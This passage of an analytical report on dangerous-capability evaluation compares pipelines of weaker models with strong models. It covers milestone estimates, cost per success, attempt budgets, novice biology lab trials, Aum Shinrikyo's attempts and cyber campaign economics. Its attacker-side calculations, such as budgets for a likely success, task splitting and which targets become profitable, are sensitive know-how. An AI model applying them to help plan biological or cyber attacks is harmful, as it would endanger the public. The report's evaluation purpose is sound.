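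Gowda says that for this to work, someone must have named every object, software must be able to list them all, and each operation must come from a fixed set and either apply cleanly or fail cleanly. File systems and databases meet these conditions, but a photograph does not. The paper gives examples from outside 3D editing but reports no measurements for them. The finding probably extends to lookups and other routine parts of larger tasks, where ordinary software can do the work. It gives little reason to expect equal scores on a stage that needs judgement, such as naming unlabelled shapes.

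One such stage can limit the reliability of a whole pipeline. If software does four of five stages perfectly and the weaker model succeeds at the remaining one 5% of the time, an attempt at the whole task succeeds 5% of the time. Retries can raise that rate only if the hard stage has a checker, and there may be no known way to check a stage that nobody knows how to divide.

Finding a good division can take expertise. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* cites an audit by Jwalapuram and colleagues that included a financial task, in which models had to track investors' transactions alongside long tables of prices. A division designed by an expert raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5, while automated systems for organising teams of models improved on the undivided approach by at most 6.6 points. Meyerson and colleagues took the division into steps as given, and they describe finding good divisions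 automatically as an open question.

The audit also shows that a division that helps one model may barely help another. The expert's version raised the score of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, from 26.1 to 36.1, but raised GPT-4o's only from 22.1 to 22.6. The stages were probably still too hard for GPT-4o, so shorter histories would not have helped much. To find out what weaker models can do, an experimenter has to design the stages around those models' abilities instead of reusing a division that worked for a stronger one.

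### Estimating the whole task from its stages

When complete successes are rare, testers can estimate the overall success rate by testing each stage separately and multiplying the rates. Phuong and colleagues proposed this in 2024 for dangerous-capability tests and called it the milestone method. The tester starts the model at each stage as if it had completed the earlier ones, and records how often it completes that stage.

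The method uses test runs efficiently. For the task with five stages at 50% each, 500 stage runs would allow 100 complete attempts, which would produce about three successes and an estimate of 3.1%, with a standard error of 1.7 percentage points. Running each stage 100 times instead would give the same estimate with a standard error of about 0.7 points.

In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) checked whether such estimates are right. They chose ten tasks whose steps build on each other, most of them from GAIA, a set of problems for general AI assistants. They ran a model 100 times on each whole task and 100 times on each stage, using GPT-4o, or the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo for easier tasks. Each stage run started from the work of a run that had passed the previous stage.

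When a complete run had to pass every stage in sequence to count as a success, the estimates were good, and the measured success rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval on only one of the ten tasks. When only the final answer mattered, it fell outside the interval on seven, and the estimates were consistently too low. Models can reach a right answer while skipping a stage or taking the stages in a different order, and multiplying the stages' success rates leaves out those successes. Højmark and colleagues expect the error to be larger on more complex tasks, which usually allow more ways to reach the answer.

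They also tested a method in which a human expert picks the most promising of several proposed actions at each step. The estimated success rate shrinks more the further down the model's own ranking the expert has to go. This method did even worse, because the formula at least halves the estimate at every step, even when the expert takes the model's first choice, so a model that never needed help on a ten-step task would get an estimated success rate of about one in a thousand.

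Averaging over easy and hard tasks makes estimates too low, as it does for the all-success rate. The bookkeeping experiment in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* shows a small error in this direction. The paper used step-by-step error rates to predict that the single conversation would get every scored transaction right on 46% of the 20-transaction lists and 1% of the 50-transaction lists. The actual figures were 50% and 6%.

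Estimates can also be too high if stages are tested on cleaner input than the pipeline would produce, because a stage that succeeds on perfect input may fail on input that contains an unnoticed mistake. In the bookkeeping experiment, the prediction for the split system included a measured handoff loss and was within nine percentage points of the observed result at each length (61%, 27% and 7% predicted, against 69%, 24% and 11% observed). This is encouraging, but the experiment covered only one model and one task.

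The estimate also has to account for retries. Suppose a tester runs each of four stages ten times and every run fails. By the calculations of Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, the tester can then claim with 97.5% confidence that an operator's chance of completing the task is at most 1%. This claim holds for an operator with up to 169 stage runs if every failure erases all progress, but only up to ten if progress is kept. To make the same claim about an operator with ten times as many runs, the tester needs roughly ten times as many failed runs if progress is kept, but fewer than twice as many if it is erased. Both calculations assume that no stage is easier in real use than in the test, which the test can't confirm.

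The missing routes that Højmark and colleagues found are a bigger problem for the strong baseline than for the pipeline. A pipeline with fixed stages has to go through them in order, so multiplying its stage success rates may be reasonable once the tester has measured the handoffs. A strong model doing the whole task can take another route, so an estimate based on stages would understate its success rate and make the pipeline look better by comparison. Testers should therefore run the strong baseline on the whole task, even if they can test the pipeline only in parts.

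## What does cost per success show that a success rate does not?

Cost per success shows whether an attacker could afford to keep trying until an attempt works, even when the success rate is low enough to look like failure. If 1% of attempts succeed and each costs $1, a success costs about $100 on average, which many attackers could easily afford. Irregular uses this example to argue that evaluators should report cost per success alongside the success rate.

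The measure counts spending on failed attempts too. For a system with a known success rate p and an average cost per attempt c, it follows from the expected number of attempts, N. The operator makes one attempt and, with chance 1 − p, is back at the start. So N = 1 + (1 − p) × N, which gives N = 1/p, and therefore:

cost per success = c / p

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, use the same formula, which assumes that attempts are independent.

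Irregular gives results for a leading model on two of its own cyber challenges.

| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost of a run | Cost of a successful run | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Second | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

Successful runs are cheap because they stop when they reach the goal, while many failed runs continue to the limit. Quoting only the cost of a successful run would understate the cost per success by a factor of 78 for the first challenge and 135 for the second.

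Irregular concludes that evaluators should treat challenges like these as practically solved. It sells security evaluations, so it has a commercial interest in people taking such results seriously, but anyone can check the division. Irregular also doesn't say how many runs the rates come from, which is a bigger problem. For example, one success in 24 runs would give a rate of about 4.16%. If that is what happened, the 95% confidence interval for the cost per success on the second challenge would run from about $190 to $38,000.

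### When the weaker system is cheaper

A pipeline can have a lower cost per success, c/p, than the strong baseline even if it succeeds less often. Suppose an attempt in the running example costs $0.50 with the pipeline and $20 with the baseline. The pipeline then costs $0.50/0.05 = $10 per success, and the baseline costs $20/0.60 = $33. The pipeline is a twelfth as likely to succeed on each attempt, but each attempt costs a fortieth as much. With the other figures unchanged, the pipeline would remain cheaper per success until its cost per attempt rose to $1.67 or its success rate fell to 1.5%.

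A weaker model can cost more per success than a stronger one, even when its tokens are cheaper. In *OpenRUA* (2026), where AI agents controlled robots, Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest token prices of three Anthropic models but cost $93.30 per success, compared with $18.90 for Opus 5 and $11.20 for Fable 5.1. Sonnet 5 succeeded in only 24% of its attempts, while Opus 5 succeeded in 72.5% and Fable 5.1 in 75%. It also typically took 301 turns, compared with 103 for Opus 5 and 73 for Fable 5.1.

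Which model has the lowest cost per success also depends on the difficulty of the task. Erol and colleagues estimated the cost of a correct answer when the user can pay either a model or a human expert, whichever is cheaper for each problem. On simple addition, the cost was lowest with small models. On problems from AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, the average cost was $14.67 with GPT-4o mini, a small model, and $2.03 with o3-mini, a reasoning model. Dangerous tasks that only strong models can do are likely to be more like the AIME problems, unless dividing them produces stages that are easy for weaker models.

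Erol and colleagues also tested voting, which can make weak models more accurate. Taking the majority of three or four answers did not lower the best available cost on any of their six datasets, because the gain in accuracy did not make up for the cost of the extra calls. Voting may still be worth its cost in a long chain, where one wrong step can waste all the work before it.

An average cost per success over many tasks can mislead, just as an average success rate can. If the pipeline's 5% success rate came from one task that it always solves and 19 that it never solves, its cost per success would still be $10, but no amount of money would buy a success on any of the 19. A tester therefore has to calculate the cost per success separately for the dangerous task.

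### Budgeting for bad luck

The cost per success is an average, and an unlucky operator can pay much more. In the running example, the pipeline needs 20 attempts per success on average, costing $10, but 36% of operators who spend $10 will have no success. For a 95% chance of at least one success, the chance that all k attempts fail, (1 − p)^k, has to fall to 5%, which takes about 3/p attempts when p is small. The pipeline would need 59 attempts, costing $29.50. Irregular's first challenge would need 175 runs, costing about $670, three times the published average.

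The strong baseline needs four attempts, or $80, for the same assurance, so the pipeline is still cheaper. An operator with only $20 could make 40 pipeline attempts, with an 87% chance of at least one success, or one baseline attempt, with a 60% chance.

When the aim is to get one success from a fixed budget, however, the system with the lowest cost per success is not always the best choice. Dong and Shigida (2026), in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, show that the operator should instead pick the system with the highest value of:

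−ln(1 − p) / c

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A budget B covers B/c attempts, and the probability that they all fail is (1 − p)^(B/c). This probability is lowest when the quantity above is highest. The calculation assumes that the budget is much larger than the cost of one attempt.

When p is small, −ln(1 − p) nearly equals p, so both measures rank systems in the same order. The rankings can differ when one system succeeds often. If the baseline's price fell to $8 an attempt, its cost per success would be $13.33, still above the pipeline's $10. But $24 would buy three baseline attempts with a 93.6% chance of at least one success, or 48 pipeline attempts with a 91.5% chance. The baseline costs more per success on average but is less prone to long runs of failures.

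An operator who needs several successes together can calculate the cost of a complete set. *Claw-Eval* (2026) does this for three trials per task by dividing the cost of all three trials by the share of tasks that a model solved every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved more tasks in all three trials than Gemini 3 Flash did (68.3% against 48.4%), but each of those tasks cost $2.06 with Sonnet and $0.31 with Gemini. In the running example, a set of five successes would cost about $1,300 with the baseline and $8 million with the pipeline, if the operator pays for all five attempts in every set.

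### How long to let each attempt run

Both c and p depend on when the tester stops an attempt. An earlier cutoff lowers c by reducing spending on hopeless attempts, but it also lowers p by ending some attempts that would have succeeded.

In a joint study, AISI and Irregular each ran some of their private cyber tasks on leading models released before and during November 2025. They set much larger limits than usual, 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular, and used software that let the models keep track of a long history. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, for about 8% of AISI's tasks the models succeeded only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. At the higher limit, a run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Most of Irregular's challenges cost up to $20 a run, though a few hard ones approached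 $100.

These sums are small enough that a tester who stops at 10 million tokens could miss successes that an attacker could easily afford. AISI cautions that it had too few runs to estimate success rates precisely.

On subsets of difficult challenges, both organisations found that cost per success first fell and then rose as the limit grew. Hardly any attempts succeed under very short limits, while the extra spending under very long ones goes mostly to attempts in which the model has already made a fatal error or reached a problem it can't solve. The cheapest limit depends on the model and the tasks, so AISI recommends calculating cost per success at several limits.

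The token limit with the highest success rate often doesn't have the lowest cost per success. If every attempt used all its tokens, doubling the limit would lower the cost per success only if it more than doubled the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. On the same assumption, the model would use 40 million tokens per success with the lower limit and 167 million with the higher one. Real attempts stop when they succeed, so the gap would be smaller, but an attacker might still spend less per success by making many short attempts. Short attempts don't work for tasks that no model can finish within the lower limit.

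Dong and Shigida found that repeated single calls to a model solved more competitive programming problems for the same money than an agent that could write, run and debug programs. They used 216 problems, with up to $2 to spend on each, and the result held even when the agent's budget paid for three separate runs. On one problem they examined closely, the agent's cost grew almost with the square of the number of calls, because each call processed a longer history. They tested only one agent system, on self-contained problems with an automatic judge. Some other tasks, such as exploring a computer network, can't be done in a single call.

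A fixed limit can also bias a decomposition experiment against the strong baseline. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that agents need more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled person longer. One simulated network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens. A limit on each model run might never affect a pipeline's short stages but stop the baseline before it could finish the whole task, which would make the baseline look expensive or incapable.

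More spending doesn't help with every kind of task. On HealthBench, a set of medical tasks, AISI found that every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that larger budgets help most when agents can check their own work.

### Open and proprietary models at the same cost limit

Cost can change how models that anyone can download compare with those that a company controls. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) gave both kinds of model three attempts at each of 39 security challenges, usually with a limit of $2.10 per attempt. The paper's published cost per solved challenge covers all three rounds of attempts, so it is about three times the cost per successful attempt. The table shows the cost per successful attempt, calculated from the paper's totals.

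| Model | Limit per attempt | Success rate | Cost per successful attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $2.10 | 94.1% | $0.39 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | $2.10 | 86.4% | $0.48 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | $0.80 | 76.1% | $0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.10 | 76.2% | $1.06 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $2.10 | 9.4% | $0.14 |

When given the lower limit, DeepSeek v4 Flash, an open model, matched Claude Opus 4.8's success rate at about a third of the cost per success. However, GPT-5.5 succeeded more often than either and cost only slightly more than the cheaper DeepSeek setting, so the open model had no general price advantage.

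The two DeepSeek rows come from the same runs. Kassianik and colleagues applied the $0.80 limit afterwards, counting any attempt that had spent more as a failure. Raising the limit to $2.10 added 12 successes, which cost about $1.54 each, several times the average for the others. The $0.48 average gives little idea of what solving the harder challenges would cost.

GPT-5.6 Sol looks cheapest in the table only because it refused 106 of its 117 attempts, and a refusal costs almost nothing. In a later run, after OpenAI had verified the testers' account, Sol succeeded 87.2% of the time. Kassianik and colleagues warn that other conditions may also have changed between the runs. Even so, a strong baseline that refuses most attempts can't show how much the capability costs without safeguards. Testers should report refusals separately, or they may treat a stronger model's refusals as a measure of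 its ability when they compare it with a pipeline.

### Costs that the model bill leaves out

The bill for using a model covers only part of what an operator spends. Someone also has to divide the task, build the software that joins the stages and check the results. Kassianik and colleagues, for example, exclude the time analysts spend reviewing outputs and some of the computing infrastructure.

Any extra cost per attempt raises the cost per success more for the system that fails more often. At a success rate of p, an extra x dollars per attempt adds x/p dollars to the cost per success, which is 20x dollars for the pipeline in the running example and 1.67x dollars for the baseline. If a person has to spend $5 worth of time checking each output, the pipeline costs $110 per success and the baseline about $42. The pipeline costs more per success than the baseline once checking costs more than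 $1.27 per attempt.

*The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026) suggests how often answers would need checking. GPT-6 Astra made four attempts at each of 262 tasks that involved working out how software operates. It succeeded at least once on 260, but on 69 it produced both right and wrong answers. The any-success rate leaves out the cost of identifying the right ones.

The operator may have to pay the cost of dividing the task only once. Suppose an expert charges $2,000 to design the pipeline. The pipeline saves about $23 per success compared with the baseline, so the design pays for itself after 86 successes. An operator who wants only one success would spend $2,010 on average with the pipeline and $33 with the baseline. If someone else has already published a working pipeline, the design cost largely disappears. If the operator has no access to the strong model, the baseline's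 price is irrelevant and all that matters is whether they can afford the pipeline.

The risk of being caught also adds to the cost of each attempt. In the running example, a 1% chance of losing $127 on each attempt would cancel the pipeline's advantage, and most people value their freedom at far more than that. Cost per success is most useful for attackers who can keep trying and are limited mainly by money.

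These costs vary between actors. Irregular notes that a skilled group might invest in its own tools and pay less per success than the evaluators did, while someone who can't reproduce the evaluators' setup might pay more. Evaluators should therefore not treat a cost per success just above an attacker's likely budget as safe.

### Falling prices and zero successes

A cost per success can go out of date quickly. Erol and colleagues estimated that between May 2024 and February 2025, the lowest cost of a correct answer halved every 2.6 months on one set of mathematics problems and every 7.1 months on another, AIME. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that the cost of running one set of general AI evaluations fell about 73-fold a year. Prices may fall at different rates for different systems, so whether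 a pipeline or a baseline costs less per success can also change.

Prices change, so *ARE-bench* (2026) states the date of the prices it uses in its tests of AI research agents. Another option is to report usage in tokens, so that readers can apply new prices later. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) calculates tokens per success for coding agents, including the tokens in failed runs. Token counts work well for one model over time but can't replace dollars when comparing different models. In *Claw-Eval*, DeepSeek V3.2 used about twice as many tokens per attempt as Claude Opus 4.6 and cost a ninth as much.

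If no attempt succeeds, the cost per success is undefined, because the tester would be dividing by zero. Irregular recommends reporting how much the tester spent before stopping, including on tools and human help. A task still unsolved after $10,000 is very different from one abandoned after $2.

The amount spent also gives a rough lower limit on the cost per success. After n failures in a row, the success rate p is at most about 3/n (with 95% confidence). If each attempt costs c, the cost per success is therefore at least about c × n/3, or a third of the total spent. After $10,000 without a success, a success would probably cost at least $3,300 with the same system and setup, while after $2 the limit is only 67 cents.

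## Which measure fits a single biological attack?

The argument for the any-success rate is that one successful attack could kill a great many people. A group that fails nine times and succeeds on the tenth does as much harm as one that succeeds at once, so the all-success rate is irrelevant. Even a small chance of success matters, because a 1% chance of killing 100,000 people amounts to an average of 1,000 deaths.

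When the success rate per attempt, p, is small, the any-success rate gets high only if the group has many attempts, and physical attempts are slow, expensive and hard to hide. A group with a 2% success rate and two attempts has about a 4% chance of succeeding, and it would need 35 attempts for an even chance. If each attempt also has a chance d of failing and getting the group caught, the group's chance of ever succeeding can't exceed p/(p + d), however many attempts it is willing to make. With only a few attempts, k, the any-success rate is roughly k × p, so a group that can't get more attempts can improve its chances only by raising p.

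Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different parts of the task, because a group can repeat its questions to an AI model far more easily than it can repeat its physical work.

### Cheap advice and expensive attempts

Write a for the chance that a piece of advice is right, and w for the chance that the physical work succeeds when it follows right advice. If wrong advice always leads to failure, the success rate of a physical attempt is:

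p = a × w

Suppose a pipeline's advice is right 10% of the time and the physical work then succeeds with probability w = 20%, so p = 2%. If the group asks for advice 50 times, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one answer is right. If the group can't tell which answers are right, it will still act on a right one only 10% of the time, and p stays at 2%. If it can always tell, p rises to almost 20%, and asking more questions can't raise it above w.

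The table compares this pipeline with a strong baseline whose advice is right 60% of the time. Each group makes two physical attempts and gets new advice for each one, and w is the same for both systems.

| The group's ability to check advice | Chance of a success with the pipeline | Chance of a success with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 23% |
| Rejects 80% of wrong answers | 14% | 32% |
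| Rejects all wrong answers | 36% | 36% |

The pipeline matches the baseline for a group that can check advice perfectly, but is about a sixth as useful to a group that can't check it at all. The any-success rate on written answers is therefore a reasonable measure of what a pipeline offers an expert. For a novice, the better measure is how often the answer they would act on is right. Voting may not help when only 10% of answers are right.

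A group that can't check advice may also stick with a bad plan. In the pipeline example, ten attempts give an 18% chance of success with new advice each time, but only 9% if the group follows the same advice throughout.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether access to large language models (LLMs) helps people with little laboratory experience do physical laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that together stand in for producing a virus. Everyone had internet access but no human guidance. The organisers randomly selected 77 people to also have access to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had no AI.

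The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Participants could attempt each task as often as they liked in up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, so the result is the share of people who succeeded within that time rather than a success rate per attempt.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
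| Completed the easiest core task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Median attempts to succeed at the easiest core task | 3 | 4 |

AI did not improve the main outcome. On the easiest core task, however, the AI group succeeded more often and, on average, about six days sooner, though the difference in success rate narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the organisers tracked across four of the tasks. Because the numbers were small, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks after the trial and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes a modest harm, no effect and a more than twofold gain.

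The same statistical model estimates a gain of 1.32 for the whole core sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. It would be wrong to cube the 1.42 to cover the three core tasks, which would give almost a threefold gain, because AI seemed to help with some tasks and not others, and the same person must succeed at all three to complete the sequence.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the non-profit that ran the trial, takes the main result as grounds for "some confidence" that AI had no large effect. This seems right if "large" means the rise the organisers had planned for, from 18.8% to 40.4%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of 9.9 percentage points to a gain of 6.9. But a gain of 6.9 points would roughly double the internet group's rate, so the trial can't rule out an effect that would matter a great deal for a dangerous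 task. The organisers calculated that a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion.

The trial's conditions could bias the result in either direction. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain the materials themselves and never had to join the tasks into one continuous project, so a real novice would probably do worse. But 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and someone with more practice using AI might have done better. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the trial as an estimate of the worst that current models could enable.

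The trial also did not test decomposition. It compared novices using leading models with novices using no AI, and no group had to rely on weaker models or a pipeline. It is relevant here because it shows how rarely novices completed the physical work and how few attempts they made. Those who succeeded at either of the two harder core tasks typically needed two attempts, but that figure excludes everyone who never succeeded.

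### Could the novices pick out the right advice?

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study of eight sets of biology tasks done entirely on a computer, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The review contrasts this result with the laboratory trial and suggests that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with physical work.

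Lack of manual skill could explain the contrast, but so could bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans examined the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks from the trial to see where people went wrong. They concentrated on one core task, which began with choosing materials from a list. Someone with the right knowledge could make this choice on a computer, before any physical work.

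Choosing the right materials seems to have been a bigger problem than it appeared in the original analysis. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials, and 56 of those requests included the right ones. Only 12 people completed the task, so most of the failures appeared to come from the physical work. But many people had requested several options at once. According to their notebooks, only 33 used the right materials in their last attempt, and 29 of those also used a suitable method.

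| How success at the choice is counted | People out of 60 | Share of them who completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Right materials were somewhere in the request | 56 | 21% |
| Person used the right materials | 33 | 36% |
| Person used the right materials and a suitable method | 29 | 41% |

Counting the choice of materials as correct if the right ones appear anywhere is like measuring the any-success rate of the advice. That count gives 93%, but 55% of people used the right materials. The choice of count also changes the estimate of w. Among people who had the right materials and method, 41% completed the task, about twice the share that the 93% figure implies.

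The 41% may be too optimistic for the whole group, because people who chose well may also have been better at the physical work. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know whether the others would have failed anyway. They also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes they found and respond better to badly written questions. If so, a novice today would depend less on the ability to check advice, and the trial's results may already be outdated.

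If the strongest models gave novices better advice, it would be harder for a pipeline of weaker models to match them. In the earlier example, if the baseline's advice became right 90% of the time, a group that couldn't check it would have a 33% chance of success in two attempts, while the pipeline's chance would stay at 4%. The gap would close if the weaker models improved too, or if the pipeline could check its own answers.

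Defenders could also benefit when users can't check the advice they get. Scale AI, a company that runs its own studies of novices using AI, suggests that plausible but wrong answers to high-risk questions may deter misuse better than refusals, which users can easily recognise and work around. Such answers lower *a* without giving the user a reason to look elsewhere. They would do little against someone who can check them, and they would mislead legitimate researchers whose questions a system wrongly treated as dangerous.

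### How many attempts does a determined group get?

The best-documented case is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with about 10,000 members by 1995 and millions of dollars to spend on weapons. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) reconstructs the history of its weapons programmes using interviews with key members. Bleek, who worked on an early stage of that research, summarises its findings on the biological programme in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

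The cult attempted biological attacks at about six places in 1990 and made several more attempts in 1993. Counting each place and occasion separately gives at least ten attempts, none of which appears to have harmed anyone. However, they came from only about three separate efforts to produce a weapon, and Bleek thinks the most plausible explanation is that the cult never obtained anything harmful. If so, attempts that used the same useless material had no chance of success. k was closer to three than ten for estimating an any-success rate.

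Failure did not stop the cult at first. It went ahead in 1990 even though its own tests had shown no effect, and according to Bleek, the lack of consequences for its early actions emboldened it. The main interruption came when police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The cult thought a raid was imminent and dismantled its facilities, but it started again in 1992. In 1993, neighbours complained and the police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the cult's chemical attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Repeated failure eventually led the cult to abandon biological weapons for chemical ones, which killed people.

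This suggests that the chance of being stopped, d, can be low even for a group that fails conspicuously, and that many attempts help little if the group can't work out why it is failing. One unusual cult in the 1990s is weak evidence for either claim. A group today might face more alert police, and it might also have an AI model to help it diagnose its mistakes. Such help would raise p from one attempt to the next, so an any-success rate calculated from independent attempts would be too low. In the laboratory trial, the AI group needed fewer attempts at the easiest core task, which is weak evidence that models can already provide some of this help.

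Automation could also increase the number of attempts. Yellowstone Public Radio's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026) describes a project at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks in which an OpenAI model directed more than 30,000 automated experiments in six months. The company says this reduced the cost of making a protein by 40%, but the results have not been peer reviewed. Its founders say people still have to provide the right questions and constraints. Each experiment tested a small piece of work in a well-equipped commercial laboratory, which is very different from a complete attempt at an attack. A group with access to such a laboratory might get thousands of tries at some stages but only one or two at the last. Testers should therefore estimate the number of attempts separately for each stage.

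### One group or many

A group deciding whether to attempt an attack cares about its own chance of success, but a government also has to consider how many groups might try. Suppose 50 groups each use the pipeline twice, with a 2% chance of success per attempt. Each group has about a 4% chance of success, but the chance that at least one of the 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%.

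With so many attempts, the any-success rate no longer distinguishes well between systems. If the same 50 groups used the strong baseline without a way to check its advice, p would be 12% and at least one success would be almost certain. The expected number of successes shows the difference more clearly, at two with the pipeline and 12 with the baseline. For society as a whole, this number is useful alongside the chance of at least one success, because a second attack would do further harm.

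A less reliable system can do more harm if it is much easier to obtain, because more groups may use it. Suppose a developer restricts the strong model so well that only five groups obtain it, while 50 can download the less reliable pipeline. The five groups have a 72% chance of at least one success between them, compared with 87% for the 50 groups.

The 87% assumes that the groups' results are independent. If all 50 download the same pipeline and get the same advice, there is a 90% chance that the advice is wrong and every group fails, so the chance of at least one success falls to about 10%. The average number of successes is still two, because about 20 of the 100 attempts succeed in the 10% of cases when the advice is right. A shared pipeline therefore makes an attack less likely but could lead to many at once.

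The figure of 50 groups is only an illustration. Bleek, writing about 15 years ago, counted only two known non-state efforts of this kind, including Aum's. Most people who could use a pipeline would never want to, and the number who would want to is probably the most uncertain quantity in the calculation.

A survey by Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, gives some idea of how specialists connect novices' success with the risk to society. The 77 respondents were biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with strong records. Before seeing the laboratory trial's results, they gave a median prediction that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, about five times the actual figure. They also estimated the risk that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion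 of damage. Most of those who answered again after the trial either lowered their estimate or left it unchanged.

The forecasters then considered a hypothetical repeat in which 25% of novices with AI completed the tasks, compared with 5% of those without. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold gain in the laboratory only roughly doubled the estimated risk, presumably because an attacker faces other obstacles and because some of the risk, such as the laboratory accidents included in the definition of an outbreak, doesn't come from novices using AI. These estimates are opinions, not measurements, but they suggest that testers shouldn't assume a difference in completion rates produces an equally large difference in risk.

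### What a pipeline would have to show

A pipeline matches a strong model on this kind of task only if it helps people complete the whole task about as often as the strong model does, with the same small number of physical attempts. The people choosing among the pipeline's answers should have no more expertise than the attackers the test is meant to represent. If an expert picks out the good advice, the result applies only to groups that have such an expert.

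The experiment would also need a group with no AI, because matching the strong model is informative only if the strong model itself helps. In the laboratory trial, people with leading models completed the core tasks no more often than people with only the internet, so a pipeline that gave no help at all could have matched that result.

By a standard calculation, a direct test would need about 435 people in each group, nearly six times as many as the trial had, for an 80% chance of telling a 5% completion rate from a 10% rate. One of the trial's authors, in a post for the evaluation organisation METR (2026), says that the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. He expects another model to be easy to add once a trial has recruited its participants, and he recommends running such trials about every six months. No laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to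 have been published, and Rodriguez and colleagues still refer to trials with more advanced models as future work. Forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected only 7% of the AI group to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat.

A cheaper approach is to measure a and w separately. Testers could give novices many written tasks and record how often the pipeline's first answer is right, how often any of its answers is right, and how often the novice picks a right answer. They could then multiply the last of these rates by an estimate of w from a laboratory trial. This assumes that the success of the physical work doesn't depend on which system gave the advice. A stronger model might explain things better or help more when something goes wrong, which would make the estimate too favourable to the pipeline.

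People disagree about how much physical evidence to require. Hong and colleagues argue that safety assessments must include tests in real laboratories because written tests may overstate how much AI helps. At the launch of the Aum study, Danzig also stressed the need for practical experience, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). METR's post accepts that laboratory trials are useful but notes that they may underestimate what models can do in real use. It argues that companies should develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them.

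Part of the disagreement is about whether a or w is the main obstacle. If w is very low, neither a pipeline nor a strong model can give a novice much chance of success, so the difference between them matters little. If bad advice is the main obstacle, a stronger model could help a lot, and so could a pipeline that gave equally good advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that bad choices explain more of the failures than the original trial suggested, at least on one task. But 17 of the 29 people who had the right materials and a suitable method still failed.

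## Which measure fits a long autonomous cyber campaign?

The best measure for a cyber campaign depends on what would end it. Irregular distinguishes attacks on many targets, which can continue as long as the attacker has money, from an attack on one defended target, which a single failure can expose. Cost per success fits attacks on many weak targets, and the chance of success in the first few attempts fits an attack on one defended target. If a campaign has to run for days without supervision, the AI's own mistakes can end it even if no defender notices anything, so the best measure is how often the system makes an error it can't recover from.

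A single campaign can call for more than one measure of success. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, which describes a system for scoring the difficulty of cyber operations, works through a ten-step scenario based on the reported methods of a Russian espionage group. The attacker first targets many victims quickly and openly, then picks out the valuable ones and works quietly to keep access to them. A pipeline might handle the opening cheaply and fail at everything after it, so testers would need to measure the opening and the later steps separately.

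### Many weak targets

Suppose a pipeline attacks 30 targets once each, with a 10% chance of success against each. On average, three attacks succeed, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^30, or 96%. The attacker doesn't need all 30 to succeed, which has a chance of one in 10^30.

The any-success rate hardly separates the two systems, as was the case with many groups attempting a biological attack. A strong baseline with a 60% chance against each target would have an any-success rate of almost 100%, barely above the pipeline's 96%, but would average 18 successes. Cost per success reflects the scale of the harm. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, an operator who spends a budget B gets B × p/c successes on average, so the system with the lowest cost per success produces the most victims for the money.

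Cost per success also determines which targets are worth attacking. If a success is worth V to the attacker, an attempt that costs c and succeeds with probability p brings in p × V on average, so it is profitable only if V is greater than c/p, the cost per success. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* gives the example of a 50-person software company that has been fairly safe from expert attackers because they had more valuable targets, not because its defences were good. If the cost per success fell from $10,000 to $500, a company worth $2,000 to an attacker would become a profitable target. A pipeline could therefore do harm by lowering the cost of attacks, even if skilled attackers could already do everything it does.

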